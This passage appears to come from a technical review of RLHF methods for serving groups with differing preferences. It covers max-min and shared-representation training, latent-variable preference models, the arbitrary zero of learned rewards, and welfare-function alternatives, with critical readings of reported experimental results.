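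| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | GSM8K, MaxMin | GSM8K, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True rewards | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

The results on film reviews fit the theory well. MaxMin-RLHF serves the minority worse as the minority's share falls, and sharing features recovers much of the loss. At a 1% share, SharedRep-RLHF does better for the minority than MaxMin-RLHF does at 20%. It also raises the majority's score at the 1% share from 0.445 to 0.693, presumably because a badly estimated minority reward can make the policy worse for both groups.

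The GSM8K results are less clear. MaxMin-RLHF does better when the minority's share is 15% or 20%, which makes sense if the minority then has enough data of its own. But it also does better at 1% than at 5%, and SharedRep-RLHF gets slightly worse as the minority's share grows. Neither pattern follows from the theory. The reported margins of error are only 0.002 to 0.004, so they probably don't include the variation between training runs, which may be large.

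In a third test, on dialogue, the majority cared mostly about harmlessness and the minority only about helpfulness. Here the majority had the lower scores. At a 1% minority share, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. This result is worse by the max-min standard because the worst-off group's score fell, although Mukherjee and colleagues emphasise the minority's gain.

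It is also unclear why the shared layer helps. Every test had two groups and $K$ was at least 2, so each group could have had its own column of $B$. The shared layer therefore did not restrict the possible linear rewards, and any benefit must come from how training proceeds. Perhaps the majority's data quickly shape useful features, which the minority's weights can then use. Mukherjee and colleagues also chose $K$ after comparing results for several values, which gives their method some advantage over MaxMin-RLHF.

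### Doing without fixed groups

Other methods avoid sorting people into a few groups. Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives each person a latent variable, a short list of numbers that summarises their tastes. A neural network estimates these numbers from a handful of the person's comparisons, and the reward model takes them as an extra input. VPL can represent people who fall between groups, but it needs several comparisons from each person.

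PAL, which Chen and colleagues introduced the same year, builds on ideal-point models, which place people and answers in the same space and assume that a person prefers whichever answer is closer to their own point. In PAL, each person's point is a mixture of a few shared prototypes, so fixed groups are the special case in which everyone's point matches a prototype exactly. *One for All* (2022) works out when comparisons determine both people's points and a common measure of distance. Everyone's comparisons help determine the measure of distance, while each person's point depends on their own comparisons. SharedRep-RLHF divides the learning in much the same way.

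Distributional preference learning (DPL), from Siththaranjan and colleagues, needs no record of who made each comparison. It predicts a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score, and a wide distribution suggests that people may disagree about the answer. DPL doesn't identify who disagrees with whom, so it doesn't supply the group rewards that max-min training requires. The result from Saravanan and colleagues also applies here, so anonymous data on a single pair can't determine whether a wide spread reflects groups with opposing preferences or indifference.

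VPL and PAL seem better suited to personalised models than to a single compromise policy. Max-min training could treat each person as a group, but the worst-off group might then be one careless annotator whose reward is badly estimated.

### Tests on real annotators

Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, tried clustering real people, using a dataset that records which worker made each comparison between summaries of Reddit posts. They trained GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small language model, together with a 16-number embedding for each of 21 workers, then split the workers into two clusters by their embeddings. The reward models for the two clusters correctly predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of held-out choices, compared with 52.1% for one model fitted to all 21 workers.

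Shashidhar and colleagues take this as support for clustering, but the gain is at most about one percentage point and they give no margins of error. They also don't report the pooled model's accuracy on each cluster separately, so one cluster may have been easier to predict. The bigger problem is that all three models are barely more accurate than chance, so they can't show much about how people's preferences differ. In the labelling efforts that Xiao and colleagues cite, people agreed with each other 63% to 77% of the time, so a reward model that had learned the task should do much better than 53%.

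The embeddings look a lot like noise. In an earlier run with 8 numbers per worker, the most similar pair that Shashidhar and colleagues list had a cosine similarity of 0.80 (1 means the same direction), and the most opposed pair had −0.88. Among the 210 possible pairs of 21 workers, random vectors of 8 numbers would produce about one pair above 0.8 and one below −0.8. None of the pairs they list as strikingly similar or opposed in that run appears in their list for 16 numbers. If the clusters reflected stable differences in taste, at least some of those pairs should have reappeared.

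## Training one model for the worst-off group

Even with the right groups and accurate reward models, developers have only one language model to train, and the reward models score the same answers differently. Chakraborty and colleagues train the language model for whichever group is currently worst off. In theory, ordinary RLHF on a suitably weighted sum of the groups' rewards would produce the same policy. But their method requires knowing which group is worst off, and comparisons only show how much more a group likes one answer than another.

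### The objective and the algorithm

The max-min objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\Big[\min_u\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The MaxMin objective doesn't weight groups by their share of the feedback, so a group with 1% of the people counts as much as a group with 99%. It averages each group's reward over all prompts, so a group can do badly on some prompts if it does well enough on others.

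The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Sample answers from the current policy and score them with every group's reward model.
2. Find the group with the lowest average reward.
3. Update the policy to raise that group's reward, minus the KL penalty. Chakraborty and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF.

In the two-answer example, suppose each group's rewards are centred on zero. Group A then gives answers 1 and 2 rewards of 1.10 and −1.10, and group B gives them −0.69 and 0.69. When the policy gives answer 1 more than half the time, group B has the lower reward, so the next step makes answer 1 less likely. When it gives answer 1 less than half the time, group A has the lower reward, so the next step makes answer 1 more likely. The probability of answer 1 therefore hovers around 0.50. About 61% of the steps favour group B, because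 group A's preference is stronger and each of its steps moves the policy further.

Chakraborty and colleagues point out that max-min training is a case of group distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to do well under the worst possible mixture of several known groups. A mixture's average reward is linear in the groups' weights, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the lowest reward. Any mix of these groups will therefore have an average reward at least as high as the lowest group's. Apart from fairness, this is useful when the people who supply comparisons differ from the people who use the model.

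### An equivalent single reward

Since the worst mixture is always a single group, the objective stays the same if the minimum runs over all weights $w$ that are non-negative and sum to one:

$$\max_\pi \min_w \Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\textstyle\sum_u w_u r_u\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big]$$

The expression in brackets is linear in the weights and concave in the policy. The minimax theorem therefore allows the maximum and the minimum to swap places, and guarantees a pair $(\pi^*, w^*)$ in which each is optimal given the other. So the max-min policy $\pi^*$ is also the best policy for the single reward $\sum_u w^*_u r_u$, and the usual closed form applies:

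$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\textstyle\sum_u w^*_u\, r_u(x,y)\Big)$$

All groups with positive weight tie for the lowest reward. In the two-answer example with centred rewards, group A has a weight of 0.39 and group B has a weight of 0.61, and the algorithm divides its steps between them in the same proportions.

The problem with pooling is therefore how developers learn the reward, not that they use a single reward at the end. Pooling produces the same policy, 0.76, as a weighted sum of the groups' rewards with a weight of 0.71 on group A. This gives group B more weight than weighting by share would. The implied weights also vary across prompts with the strength of each group's preferences, whereas the max-min weights are the same for every prompt.

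The theorem covers the set of all possible policies. Its guarantee doesn't extend to real training, because a neural network's objective isn't concave in its parameters. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to a related objective for models in which developers train only the last layer. Its algorithm also keeps an explicit weight for each group, which it multiplies by the exponential of the group's loss. It then rescales the weights to sum to one and takes a weighted training step. This should be steadier than switching entirely from one group to another, particularly when the estimates of each group's reward are noisy.

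### Results

Chakraborty and colleagues tried max-min training on the two models they had used to study pooling. GPT-2 learned to write film reviews that were both positive and short, so the algorithm can find a good compromise when one exists.

The larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and the three pairs of opposing instructions from the clustering experiment. For each of 50 prompts, GPT-4 judged whether the trained model's answer or the original Tulu2-7B's better suited a given group. The table shows the trained model's win rates as percentages. The ratios are for pooled reward models, and the first group in each pair is the majority.

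| Training | School-child | PhD | Concise | Informative | Friendly | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Pooled, 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 57.8 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 48.9 |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 54.8 | 48.0 | 52.1 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 46.7 |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

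Chakraborty and colleagues report that max-min training improves win rates by more than 16% on average and by over 33% for minorities. These look like relative gains over the 10:1 model for the schoolchild and PhD pair, where the average rises from 50.1 to 58.75 and the PhD group's win rate from 45.1 to 60.0. The other two pairs show smaller gains.

The 10:1 model is probably the wrong comparison, too. The paper describes the 60 training users as "evenly distributed in two clusters" before EM, and it reports only one max-min result per pair, without a ratio. If the max-min models learned from balanced groups, the fair baseline is the pooled model at 1:1. Against that baseline, the PhD group gains 8 points, and the other five gains are 3 points or less.

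With 50 prompts, the standard error of each win rate is about 7 points, so none of these gains is convincing alone. All six comparisons show a gain, which is mild evidence of a real but modest effect. The drop in the minority's win rate under pooling is better supported, because it is about 7 or 8 points in all three pairs when the group ratio goes from 1:1 to 10:1.

The paper does not test max-min training at a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority, where the minority's reward model would have far less data. When Mukherjee and colleagues ran MaxMin-RLHF on film reviews with small minorities, the minority's score fell as its share shrank.

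GPT-4's judgements also seem to depend on more than the groups' instructions. If the friendly and unfriendly judges had exactly opposite preferences, their win rates for the same model would sum to 100, but for the max-min model they sum to 113. GPT-4 must have rewarded some qualities that both groups like, so part of the gain may come from generally better answers.

### Where zero is

Adding a constant to all of group A's rewards doesn't change its preference probabilities, but it can change which group has the lowest reward, and therefore the max-min policy. In the two-answer example, a developer could shift one group's rewards to move the max-min policy anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9, the two groups' own best policies, and comparison data could not show that any of these policies was wrong.

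Chakraborty and colleagues illustrate their objective with a robot that delivers goods to two groups. A group's reward is positive if the robot reaches it and zero otherwise, so any route that misses a group has a minimum reward of zero, and the max-min route visits both. Here, zero means that a group got nothing, but rewards learned from comparisons have no natural zero. In the GPT-2 experiment, the algorithm had to compare a reward for positivity with a reward for brevity, and the data can't determine which is lower.

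Shirali and colleagues state this objection as a theorem (Proposition 3.1). They consider rules $f$ that combine the groups' rewards for an answer into one number. If $f$ must rank answers the same way for every set of rewards that fits the preferences, they conclude that $f$ must be affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. This would rule out max-min and also Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities.

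The central step is short. Write $r$ and $r'$ for the lists of group rewards for two answers, and $c$ for a list of constants, one per group. If the constants are not to matter, then

$$f(r'+c) - f(r+c) = f(r') - f(r)$$

Setting $c = -r$ turns this into $f(r'-r) - f(0) = f(r') - f(r)$. So $f - f(0)$ is additive, and a continuous additive function is linear.

However, that equation requires more than a stable ranking. The exponential of the summed rewards ranks answers the same way whatever the constants are, yet it isn't affine. The proposition is therefore slightly wrong about rankings, but it holds if the trained policy must stay the same, which is what matters in RLHF. Under max-min, changing the constants can change both the ranking and the policy.

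The proposition also combines rewards answer by answer, while MaxMin-RLHF averages each group's reward over the policy's answers before taking the minimum. The same argument works with policies in place of answers, so this difference doesn't avoid the problem.

One reply is to choose a meaningful zero for each group's rewards. Another is to minimise the largest alignment gap, often called regret. Adding a constant to a group's rewards changes its score by the same amount under every policy, so the gap stays the same. By the identity for the gap, minimising the largest gap is equivalent to max-min with each group's best achievable score set to zero. The table compares these rules in the two-answer example and gives the weight on group A that would produce each rule's policy.

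| Rule | Probability of answer 1 | Weight on A | Gap for A | Gap for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min, less-liked answer at zero | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Max-min, rewards centred on zero | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Smallest largest gap | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Max-min, favourite answer at zero | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Pooled reward model | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Share-weighted average reward | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.87 |

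Centring is easy to defend in this example. The starting model gives each answer half the time, so a centred reward measures how much a group gains over the starting model. No policy can make both groups gain, so max-min leaves the model unchanged. With centred rewards, the ideal max-min policy never leaves any group worse off than before training, which neither pooling nor averaging can guarantee. But centring also makes the starting model the baseline, so if that model already favoured one group, max-min would tend to protect the advantage.

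Regret avoids that problem but is harder to compute, since developers need to know the best score each group could achieve. Chidambaram and colleagues have a version that combines EM with direct preference optimisation. Regret also depends on which answers are available. Adding a new answer that group A loves raises A's best possible score, and this can change how the policy chooses between two old answers. With a weighted sum and fixed weights, the policy's odds of choosing one old answer over the other would stay the same.

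None of these rules solves a related problem with the units of reward. In the Bradley–Terry model, a large reward difference means that people choose consistently, not necessarily that they care much about the choice. Someone who picks the correctly spelled answer 999 times in 1,000 has a reward difference of 6.9 in its favor, three times group A's. This problem distorts the average reward as much as it distorts the max-min policy.

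### Priority for the worst off

Chakraborty and colleagues take the max-min rule from the economist Amartya Sen's work on social choice, where it represents an egalitarian view. In the rule's best-known defence, the philosopher John Rawls argued that people who didn't know what position they would occupy in society would choose institutions that made the worst position as good as possible. Rawls had in mind liberties, opportunities and income. The argument is much weaker for the length of a film review than for medical advice.

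The economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to defend average utility. He objected that max-min lets the worst-off person decide, however little that person gains and however much everyone else loses. The two-answer example shows this problem if group B is indifferent between the answers and both groups' rewards are centred on zero. The lowest reward can then never rise above zero, and the KL penalty keeps the policy at 0.50. Group A gains nothing, even though giving it the answer it prefers would not have made group B worse off.

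Prioritising the worst-off group looks better when a minority has a serious complaint. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of people slightly prefer answer 2, giving it a reward of 1 and answer 1 a reward of 0.5. The other 10% find answer 2 offensive and give it −10, but also give answer 1 a reward of 0.5. With $\beta$ at 1 and a starting model that is indifferent between the answers, the pooled policy gives answer 1 only 44% of the time. Training on the average reward raises this to 65%, minimising the largest gap raises it to 91%, and max-min raises it to over 99.9%.

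Shirali and colleagues use this example to argue for the average, which does protect a minority whose feelings are strong enough. They add that any other weights would count people unequally and need a strong justification. But if the majority's reward for answer 2 were 5 instead of 1, the average policy would give the inoffensive answer only 5% of the time, while the max-min policy would not change. Most people would probably prefer max-min if the −10 stands for a real injury, and the average if it stands for a strong distaste for bullet points.

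### Other ways to combine preferences

Even if a developer chooses to maximize average utility, the training method can fall short of that goal. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how far. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the trained policy. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, which avoids the problem of zeros and units. They also assume that a person chooses the better of two answers with probability $\sigma(s \cdot d)$, where $d$ is the difference in utility and $s$ measures how sharply people discriminate.

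If each person supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

With $s$ at 5, that is about 2.5, so in the worst case the policy achieves 40% of the best possible average. RLHF does worse, because its distortion grows at least in proportion to $s$, with about twice the slope of this bound, and exponentially in $s$ once the policy has to stay close to a starting model. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy that no other permitted policy can beat in pairwise comparisons, roughly matches the lower bound in both settings. But it can still ignore a minority. In the two-answer example, without a KL limit, it would always give answer 1, because that answer wins 76% of comparisons.

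Ramesh and colleagues also focus on the worst-off group, but without reward models. They adapt direct preference optimisation to minimise the highest loss of any group. The loss depends only on reward differences, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change it. In tests on global survey data, the method improved results for the worst-served groups and reduced the imbalance between groups. Their setting is easier in one respect, because the prompt includes the user's group, so the model can answer each group differently.

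Without that information, their objective would give 0.50 in the two-answer example. It would also give 0.50 if group B were indifferent. People who choose almost at random have a high loss under any policy, so the method can prioritize those with the least at stake. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case training may be too conservative and lower average performance, and they explore a compromise between the worst-case and average objectives.

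A developer can also choose a point between the average and the minimum. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, use the welfare function

$$J = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{(U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho}}{\rho}$$

where $U_i$ is person $i$'s utility, $w_i$ is that person's weight and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive constant. (At $\rho = 0$ a logarithm replaces the power.) With $\rho$ at 1 and equal weights, this is the average. As $\rho$ falls, low utilities count for more, and they prove that a sufficiently negative $\rho$ selects the max-min solution if there is only one. At their setting of $\rho = -5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a small improvement for someone with a utility of 0.6 counts 2.7 times as much as the same improvement for someone at 0.8.

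Ding and colleagues use this function to decide whose preferences to collect, not to train the policy directly. An AI model predicts everyone's choices, and a limited number of human labels are collected where they would raise welfare most. Utility measures how accurately the labels represent a person, so it has a meaningful zero and the same units for everyone. With human labels for 20% of comparisons and extra weight on a chosen group, the trained policies closed 75% to 86% of the gap in average predictive accuracy between using only AI labels and using only true ones. This could help with the weak reward models of small groups, although the experiments used simulated people. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* that the choice of welfare function matters a great deal for methods that apply one to the policy itself.

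Max-min training can also help produce a model that adapts to each user instead of compromising between them. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, train one model to follow weights the user states in the prompt, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. During training, an adversary keeps shifting the training examples towards the weights on which the model currently performs worst. Training took about 9 GPU hours, less than half the time of the fastest alternative they tested, and gave the best range of trade-offs on most tasks. Each user can then have a different balance, provided they know what they want and the developer lets them choose.
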